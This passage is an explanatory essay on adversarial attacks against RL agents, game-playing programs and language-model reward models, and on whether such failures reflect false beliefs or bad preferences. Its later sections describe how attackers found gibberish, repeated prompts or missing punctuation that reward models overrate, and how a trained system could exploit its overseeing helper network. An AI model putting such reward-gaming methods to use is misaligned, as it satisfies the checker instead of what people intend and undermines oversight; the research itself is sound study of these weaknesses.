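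No memoryless policy is best from every start, either. To earn 100 from state 2, a memoryless agent must take action 1 whatever it sees, but it then earns nothing if it starts in state 1. Memory helps a great deal because taking action 2 twice leads to state 2 from any start, so an agent that can count its moves then knows where it is without looking.

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) used the same example in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* to prove that even an agent with memory may have no policy that is best from every starting state. To earn the full 100, the agent needs to begin with action 2 if it starts in state 1 and with action 1 if it starts in state 2, but the attacker can make the two starts look alike.

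Kaplowitz and colleagues also measured the effect of memory in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. They found that, from the usual start, a fixed series of moves was optimal whatever the screen showed, so false screens could do no harm. They then started the game at random from one of two positions with similar screens, and calculated the best play for both agent and attacker over 12 decisions. The agent's expected return was 0.857 without an attacker, 0.759 when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did.

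Memory can also help the attacker more than the agent. In one constructed two-step game, the agent could expect a reward of 0.25 when neither side had memory, but 0 when both did, because the attacker could then base its lie in the second step on the agent's first move.

A good defence can look like incoherent preferences, which complicates the diagnosis. The agent that tosses a coin may see the same state twice and choose differently. The agent that counts its moves switches from action 2 to action 1 even if the screen never changes. An observer who assumed that the screens were accurate could conclude that these agents keep changing what they want, although each is sensibly pursuing one consistent aim.

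### Why adversarial training carries over badly

Adversarial training, the standard defence for classifiers, did little to protect these agents. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary agents, agents trained with half of their screens under attack, and agents trained with a penalty for changing their action when the screen changes slightly. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 1/255.

| Game | Ordinary: no attack | Ordinary: attack | Attacks in training: no attack | Attacks in training: attack | Penalty: no attack | Penalty: attack |
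|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,126 | 9 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the agents trained under attack played worse without an attacker and no better with one. A classifier trains on the same pictures however badly it does, but an agent's actions determine what it experiences, so attacks during training can keep it from reaching the situations it needs to learn from. This may partly explain these results, along with the weaker attacks that such training often uses.

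The penalty lowered the score without an attack in Freeway and BankHeist, but robustness doesn't always reduce performance. For a simulated humanoid robot, one version of the penalty raised the average reward from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack, and from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest attack tried.

The penalty comes from a theorem that bounds how much reward an attack can take from the agent. The bound is the largest shift the attack can cause in the agent's action probabilities, multiplied by the largest reward and by 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the last factor is 19,802. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can't lose more than 100 in total, so the bound is informative only if the shift is below about half a percentage point. The real loss may be much smaller than the bound, but the large factor reflects how far small errors can spread over a long series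 of choices.

The 2020 model had no method for finding the best policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the agent and the attacker in turns, much like the nine rounds in Go. Kaplowitz and colleagues can calculate near-optimal strategies with memory for both sides from a given starting point, but in their tests every two extra steps made the calculation take 20 to 30 times longer.

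### Perfect play and weak opponents

According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their model has no counterpart in Go. Go is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Perfect play in such a game guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, so a player who prepares for the worst opponent keeps that guarantee against the others.

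But a player can often earn more from a weak opponent by giving up this guaranteed minimum. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper earns 0.25 a game against the rival who throws rock half the time, while perfect play earns 0. But an opponent who knows paper is coming can play scissors every time and win 1 a game.

If a fraction *a* of opponents play scissors in this way and the rest are the weak rival, always playing paper earns 0.25 × (1 − *a*) − *a* on average, which is positive when *a* is below 20%. The exploitable strategy is then better, just as the less robust classifier was better when attacks were rare.

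Poker programs face the same choice. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent to exploit weak opponents by remembering earlier hands. They tested it in Leduc poker, which has only six cards. Against the kinds of weak player it had trained with, the agent won 1.10 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand, but only 0.54 when the researchers hid the earlier hands from it. Against new kinds of weak player, it won 1.16 with the earlier hands visible and 0.52 with them hidden.

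The agent also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, whose strategy nobody can exploit. Murgoci and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent didn't weaken its basic play to get its extra winnings, but the result is little evidence of how exploitable the agent is. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper also breaks even against perfect play, since it wins, draws and loses equally often, yet it is as exploitable as a strategy can be. Measuring how much the poker agent risks would require an opponent trained to beat it.

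An agent can be exploitable because it has correctly judged who it usually plays. If it then loses to an expert, it had a false belief about that opponent, but perhaps a reasonable one. In rock-paper-scissors, a rival might even favour rock while the stakes are low and switch to scissors when they rise. Diagnosing such a loss requires knowing what the agent had reason to believe about its opponent, which a record of the losing moves doesn't show.

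### Losing with true beliefs and consistent preferences

An agent may have all the information it needs and still have no good action available, whereas a classifier that has identified the right label can always output it.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple cooperative game in which one of the partner's moves leaves the victim with −1 whatever the victim does. An attacker who plays as the partner and trains only to lower the victim's score will find this move. No better belief would have prevented this loss, and the victim's preference for a higher score is sound.

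The same happened in larger games. In a simulated kitchen called Overcooked, some agents trained to do badly with unfamiliar partners stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish. In a coin-collecting game, a saboteur held every victim to a score of 0, including victims with robust training, so the scores can't be used to tell what is wrong with any of them.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow only rational attackers, meaning those whose strategy is a best response to at least one strategy a partner might use. In the simple game, this rules out the move that always makes the victim lose 1. In Overcooked, a rational attacker exposed a real mistake. An agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with a partner that moved anticlockwise around the kitchen. The agent had expected its partner to go clockwise, and the two kept blocking each other.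 Moving anticlockwise works well with a partner who does the same, so here the loss does point to a false belief.

This restriction makes no difference in zero-sum games, because any loss to the victim is a gain for the attacker. KataGo's opponents were all rational in this sense, even when their moves looked strange.

An attacker can also take away some of the agent's options. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained an attacker to remove legal moves from one player in Leduc poker, always leaving at least one move. The player's average result fell from −0.10 to −2.57 a hand, but to −1.17 when moves disappeared at random.

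The player didn't know about the attacker, so it may have lost because it was counting on moves it wouldn't get. That would be a false belief, and practice under the same restrictions should correct it. Kujur tried this with a simpler learning program.

| Training and test | Average result per hand |
|---|---|
| No moves removed | +0.05 |
| Ordinary training, moves removed only in the test | −0.58 |
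| Further training with moves removed | −2.65 |
| New training from scratch with the same moves removed | −2.71 |

The player did even worse after practicing with the restrictions than when it faced them unprepared, probably because its opponent was also learning and could exploit them. This suggests that most of the loss came from the missing moves themselves, but it isn't proof, since the learning program may have failed to find the best play still possible.

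The effect of removing an agent's moves depends largely on which moves are removed. In a chase on a five-by-five grid, Kujur found that a fleeing agent did just as well when it could never move up (0.71 against 0.70), because it took another route. When the attacker chose which move to remove at each position, the agent's score fell to −0.58.

In a resource-collecting game, the agent's result improved by 0.32 when it lost the move "up" everywhere. A rational agent can't gain from losing an option if everyone else behaves as before, because it could always have left the option unused. If the opponent had been fixed, the improvement would have meant that the agent had been misusing the move, much as the robot runner misused what it saw of the blocker. But the opponent was also learning, so the gain may have come from a change in the opponent's play.

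Anyone explaining an agent's loss should therefore check whether any policy available to the agent would have avoided it. If none would, a "no" on the correction test is no reason to suspect the agent's preferences. For example, someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint may have accurate beliefs and consistent preferences.

### Thinking for longer

Most classifiers process a picture once and answer, but many agents can spend more time on a hard decision. More search helped KataGo against the ring attack but didn't remove the weakness.

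Longer thinking helps most when the agent has the information it needs and must work out the consequences. In Go, the board and the rules contain all of that information, so a long enough search would find the capture. A falsified screen, however, may contain no information about the true state. In the game with three states, the agent could not learn which state it was in from the screen, however long it studied it. Thinking about the rules would still help, because the agent could discover that taking action 2 twice always leads to state 2.

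An agent that has misread a picture may go on reasoning from the misreading. If so, thinking longer would protect agents better against forecasting errors than against perceptual ones.

If an agent's losses shrink when it has more time to think, the most likely cause is a forecast error, possibly in the agent's forecast of its own behavior. An agent with circular preferences, for example, can escape a simple money pump by reasoning backwards from the last offer, while its preferences stay circular. If extra time makes no difference, the cause could be faulty perception, the preferences themselves, or a mistaken evaluation that the agent repeats at every step of its reasoning.

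### Preferences that reverse as the date approaches

An agent that acts over time can also have a fault that no single classification could show. Suppose an agent values a future payment at its amount divided by (1 + the number of days until it arrives). The agent can choose a payment of 100 on day 10 or 110 on day 11.

| Day of the choice | Value of 100 on day 10 | Value of 110 on day 11 | Prefers |
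|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100/11 = 9.09 | 110/12 = 9.17 | 110 |
| 1 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 | neither |
| 5 | 100/6 = 16.67 | 110/7 = 15.71 | 100 |
| 10 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | 100 |

On any one day, the agent's preferences fit a single ranking. The conflict appears only when someone compares its rankings of the same two payments on different days.

A dealer can profit from this. Suppose the agent holds a right to 100 on day 10. On day 0, the dealer offers to exchange it for 110 on day 11, for a fee of 0.05. The exchange is worth about 0.08 to the agent, so it accepts. On day 10, the dealer offers to exchange the 110 due on day 11 for 100 immediately, minus a fee of 40. The agent now values the 110 at only 55, so it takes the 60. It has also paid the 0.05 fee, and it could have had 100 on day 10 by doing nothing.

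The dealer needed no secret information, and the agent knew every amount and date. But if the agent expected to wait for the 110, it was wrong about its own future choice. An agent that foresaw the second exchange would refuse the first and keep its 100. The forecast test would therefore detect a false belief, and correcting that belief would stop the loss, even though the agent's preferences would still conflict.

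As with circular preferences, a different set of offers can exploit an agent that foresees everything. Suppose the agent has a right to 110 on day 11 and can exchange it for 100 on day 10 at no charge. On day 0 it prefers the 110, but it knows it will take the 100 when day 10 comes. It will therefore pay 0.05 on day 0 to cancel the option. It then receives the 110 on day 11, which it could have had without the fee by leaving the option unused.

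The reversal comes from the formula, not from impatience in general. If the agent instead multiplies a payment's value by the same factor γ for each day of delay, the 110 is always worth 1.1 × γ times as much as the 100. If γ is 0.99, that ratio is 1.089, so the agent prefers the 110 on every day up to day 10. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' model discount this way, so their preferences about dated rewards don't reverse.

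A single choice also can't show whether an agent discounts the future because of its preferences or its beliefs. A second agent might not mind waiting but think the payer could go bankrupt. If it puts the payer's chance of surviving for t days at 1/(1 + t), then on day 0 it values the two payments at 9.09 and 9.17, just as the first agent does. If the payer is still in business on day 10, its chance of surviving one more day is (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12. The 110 is then worth about 100.8 to the second agent, so it waits, while the first agent takes the 100.

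## When the thing fooled is a judgement of value

In the cases so far, something outside the system set the goal. The rules of Go decide who has won, so KataGo's value head can be wrong about a position, and people's labels decide what a photograph shows. No such rule decides whether an apology is tactful or a summary is helpful. To train a language model to write tactful or helpful answers, developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Attackers can fool the reward model too, but its output is a judgement of value, so it is harder to say whether the mistake is a false belief or a bad preference.

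### How a reward model learns what people like

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe the usual method:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the network so that the chosen answers score higher.
3. A language model then practises writing answers that get high scores. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the way it wrote before.

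The scores stand for predictions. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(R(A) − R(B))</sup>)

A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%, and a lead of 5 points means 99.3%. Training in step 2 raises the probability that this formula gives to the choices people made.

Those choices cover only a small part of what a language model could write. Nobody asks people to compare a helpful answer with three pages of random symbols, so the score for such text is whatever the weights produce. Some of these scores will be much too low, which does little harm, but others will be much too high, and step 3 can find those because it searches for high scores.

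### Gibberish that outscores a good answer

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a search can go. Language models write in tokens, which are numbered pieces of text. The researchers trained an attacking language model but changed what its token numbers stood for before the reward model read the result. In one version they looked up the numbers in a different model's vocabulary, and in the other they used a single random shuffle of the vocabulary. Either way, a fluent answer turned into nonsense, so the attacker had to learn which nonsense scored well from the scores alone, without access to the reward model's weights.

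The attacker trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The researchers then tested it on 100 other prompts, with eight answers to each, and compared every answer with one by GPT-5. One of the two target models had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

| Text | Top-ranked model: mean score | Beats GPT-5's answer | Second model: mean score | Beats GPT-5's answer |
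|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack with another vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for the worst thing about being a graduate student. The attacker replied with scraps of several languages and a control marker repeated many times. The top-ranked model scored this reply 36.50 and GPT-5's reply 28.75. By the formula above, the model was giving odds of about 2,300 to 1 that people would prefer the gibberish.

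The reward models don't give text high scores just because it is unfamiliar. Random tokens scored badly, and so did the shuffled text before the attacker had trained, with a mean of −18.15. When the researchers cut the answers from the first version of the attack from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the top-ranked model's score fell from above 30 to about 7. It is hard to see what feature of good writing could appear only in the last eighth of a nonsensical answer. This looks more like a blind spot than a real but forgeable cue, although the experiment didn't test whether another network could learn anything useful from these texts.

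Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this result, because the language model's vocabulary stays in order and the penalty, which Zhang and colleagues had removed, keeps its output close to normal prose.

Bukharin and colleagues looked for errors without scrambling the text. They rewarded their attacker for answers that the target scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. For comparison, they also trained a language model on the target's scores in the normal way, but for three times as long as the training that gave the best results. Four people then judged 50 pairs of answers for each method, without knowing which method had produced them. The attack succeeded on a pair if the target scored one answer higher and the people preferred the other.

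| Target | Weak spot the attack found | Attack succeeds | Overlong normal training succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | no punctuation | 79% | 18% |

The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between these models, partly because the method rewards the attacker for finding answers that a second model rates poorly. Nakkiran similarly searched for perturbations that fooled one classifier but not ten others.

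The researchers then repaired some smaller reward models. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an adversarial one, and retrained the models from scratch. After two rounds, a new attack on the repaired model no longer worked. Accuracy on an earlier version of RewardBench didn't suffer (84.0% against 83.3%), and language models could train on the repaired models' scores for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse. Adding many more pairs did harm, perhaps because the adversarial answers were too similar.

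### A false belief or a bad preference?

In some of these experiments, Bukharin and colleagues used the Llama-Nemotron model as a perfect judge to measure other reward models against, so an answer was bad by definition if Llama-Nemotron gave it a low score. In the experiment with human judges, the same network was itself attacked and gave high scores to gibberish. The network hadn't changed, but the researchers treated its scores as the standard in the first case and as fallible predictions in the second.

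If a reward model is meant to predict people's choices, its high score for gibberish is a false belief, and all three tests give this result. The attacker had used thousands of scores to learn something the reward model had wrong. The model badly mispredicted what people would choose. New examples of good and bad answers stopped the attack.

The last of these results is weaker than it looks, because retraining can change a network's preferences as well as its beliefs. The researchers also didn't have people label the added pairs. They assumed that the strange answers were worse, which was nearly always true.

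Suppose three assistants consult the same reward model, and each gets a score predicting that people will love the gibberish. Someone then reports that real readers called it nonsense.

| What the assistant wants | What it does with the report | What it writes | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that people like | treats it as better evidence than the score | a normal answer | a false belief, now corrected |
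| High scores | nothing, since the score hasn't changed | gibberish | a preference its designers didn't intend |
| Answers that people like | fails to take it in | gibberish | a false belief, still in place |

The first assistant needs little evidence to change its answer. Suppose it considers a reader's complaint ten times as likely if people in general would reject the answer as if they would prefer it. Four independent complaints then shift the odds by a factor of 10,000, from 2,300 to 1 in favour of the gibberish to about 4 to 1 against it. The second assistant would not change its answer even after a million complaints. Its preferences are coherent, like those of the car that counted passing a stop sign as a gain, and it isn't wrong about anything.

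The third assistant shows how the correction test can mislead. It behaves like the second, but only because the facts never reached the part of it that makes decisions. Before attributing the behaviour to its preferences, a tester would have to check that the assistant can repeat the report and draw other conclusions from it.

Language models don't fit neatly into any of these rows. A model trained on a reward model's scores normally doesn't use them when it answers a user. Training has made some kinds of answer more likely, but that doesn't settle whether the model is aiming at high scores, at pleasing people, or at nothing that definite.

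### Whether a person's values can be fooled

People learn what to care about in a fairly narrow range of situations. A game designed to be as addictive as possible may lie well outside that range, and so may an argument that is wrong but almost impossible to resist. An AI that tested thousands of descriptions of the future on someone to find the one they liked best would be running much the same search as the attacker that learned to write gibberish, but against a person instead of a reward model.

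But it isn't obvious what the person would be getting wrong. When a classifier labels a cat as a deer, its output conflicts with the correct label, and when a reward model scores gibberish highly, its score conflicts with people's judgements. If someone knows all the facts and still prefers the game to everything else in life, there may be nothing for that preference to conflict with.

One answer is that values are estimates, perhaps of what the person would want after long and careful thought, or of what is objectively good, if anything is. If so, they can be wrong, as perceptions can, and they will be least reliable in situations unlike any the person has known. This view fits how people talk about regret, and it explains why we would trust a preference that grew out of years of experience more than one caused by a blow to the head.

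The other answer is that a person's basic values are themselves the standard. A basic value has no further reason behind it, so lacking one doesn't make it a mistake. A person choosing between two completely alien futures could be indifferent instead of ranking them at random. If an argument then leads them to prefer one, it has probably changed what they believe about the two futures. On this view, the values themselves can go wrong only by conflicting or changing.

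Suppose someone plays the addictive game every night but would rather spend the time with friends. Every morning they pay £1 to lock the game, and every evening they pay £1 to unlock it. Their rankings at different times of day conflict, like those of the agent that valued payments differently as the date approached, and the company that sells the lock makes £2 a day. If the game instead changes their ranking permanently, they stop paying the company. Someone who holds that values are estimates could call this second outcome worse, because the person has lost the wish to stop, but someone who holds that values are the standard can say only that each set of values is bad when judged by the other.

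Many apparent errors of value are errors of fact, because people judge a situation as they picture it. A donor might give £100 to a charity with moving photographs, where it treats one child, when the same sum would treat twenty at another charity. The correction test is to tell the donor about this difference. A donor who then switches had a false belief about how much good the money was doing, while one who understands the figures and doesn't switch may care about something else, such as a personal connection with the charity.

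The test is harder to interpret with people than with a self-driving car, because people can be swayed partly by which facts they are given and in what order. Before concluding that the facts changed the donor's mind, a tester should present them in several ways, including a version written by someone who favours the first charity.

People's values can mislead them at first, and they can recognise the error later. Someone can accept an argument on Monday and find the flaw on Friday, just as they can misread a perturbed picture seen too briefly and correct themselves after a longer look. This is one reply to the dilemma that if people can recognise such errors, their values as a whole were never fooled, and if they can't, nobody could tell the errors from genuine preferences. The slower judgement is a reasonable standard as long as nobody is steering it, but an AI that chose what the person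 read between Monday and Friday could corrupt that judgement too.

### Whether a planner would fool itself

An agent that plans ahead might exploit errors in its own value judgements, as an attacker exploits errors in a reward model. For example, a machine meant to make diamonds might recognise them as hard, clear, sparkling crystals. It would predict the outcome of each plan and judge it by its current values.

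| Plan | Diamonds made | Diamonds it will later believe it made | Its judgement of the plan now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the diamond press | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewrite its own memory | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Make a cheap crystal it can't tell from diamond | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The machine has no reason to rewrite its memory. It would rate the outcome highly afterwards, but it evaluates the plan beforehand and predicts a world without diamonds. For the same reason, it would reject any plan whose only appeal is that the machine would be deceived later. A machine whose goal was to maximize the number of diamonds its future self reports would choose to rewrite its memory.

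The third plan is different because the error is already present when the machine chooses. It correctly predicts that the factory will turn out hard, clear, sparkling crystals, and by its present values they count as diamonds. The more plans the machine considers, the more likely it is to make this kind of error. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a weakness in the machine's values. A machine that considers 1,000 plans at random has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a machine that considers ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it because it scores so well. Statisticians call a milder form of this the optimiser's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high.

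A defender of the machine can reply that sensible agents start from plans like those that have worked before instead of searching at random, and making fake crystals takes different steps from making diamonds. To end up with the fakes, the machine would have to look for a flaw in its own idea of a diamond, and it has no motive to do so. Similarly, someone who picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 natural-looking portraits will probably end up with a face, but someone who adjusts pixels one by one to raise the score may end up with noise.

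The figures from Bukharin and colleagues give each side some support. Training only for high scores did run into errors, but far less often than the attacker that searched for them. However, that training ran for only three times the usual length, and a more capable planner in an unfamiliar setting would search more widely.

One could apply the correction test by telling the machine that the cheap crystal contains no carbon. If it cares about diamonds, it will drop the plan and improve its idea of what a diamond is. If it carries on, it values sparkle, and only the designers, who thought they had built a diamond-maker, have a false belief. A machine that tries to avoid gaps in its own judgement must already treat that judgement as an estimate of something else, because there would be no gaps to avoid if its present verdicts were the final standard.

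### What follows if reward models stay exploitable

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI argues that this weakness threatens most plans for getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment). Most of these plans use a helper network to train or check the main system. If the main system can exploit the helper, it may learn to satisfy the helper instead of doing what people intend. FAR.AI rates each kind of plan by how capable the main system would be of exploiting its helper and how strongly training would push it to do so.

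| Plan | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | medium | high | high |
| AI systems help people judge work that is hard to check | medium | high | high |
| A model answers hard questions by consulting copies of itself | high | low | medium |
| Imitating human examples | medium | low | low to medium |
| Tools that only inspect the finished system | low | medium | low to medium |

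These ratings are FAR.AI's own judgements, not measurements. It also judges that there is a 20% chance researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance they will solve it afterwards and a 35% chance they never will. It would count the problem as solved even if attackers could still trick an AI into giving up 10% more in a trade, as long as they couldn't cause a catastrophe. It is less worried about a main system that is exploitable but has good aims, because such a system might be able to repair itself. It would put more effort into plans that still work when the helper has weaknesses.

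Critics of the argument reply that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the language model is currently writing, not about every possible text. If the language model finds a way to fool the reward model, the trick shows up in its answers, people mark those answers down, and the reward model learns from the new labels. Weak spots then make training more expensive, because it needs more human labels, but they don't make it fail. Developers can also strengthen the penalty for unusual answers, or skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. And a model that writes gibberish is useless to its owners, who will notice and fix it.

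How convincing this is depends on how many tricks one correction removes. If every trick needs its own labels, the reward model saves little work over having people score the answers themselves. KataGo's history suggests this could happen, because practice with some rings left it open to others. The repair by Bukharin and colleagues is more encouraging, since two rounds were enough to stop new attacks of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues attacked different reward models with a different method, so their result doesn't show whether that repair would hold against scrambled text. They suggest training on their gibberish as a next step.

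Gibberish is also the easy case, because anyone can see that it is bad. Human labels can't correct the reward model's score for an answer that fools the labellers too, such as a confident explanation with a subtle mistake. The labellers will mark the answer as good, and the reward model will be predicting their choices correctly.
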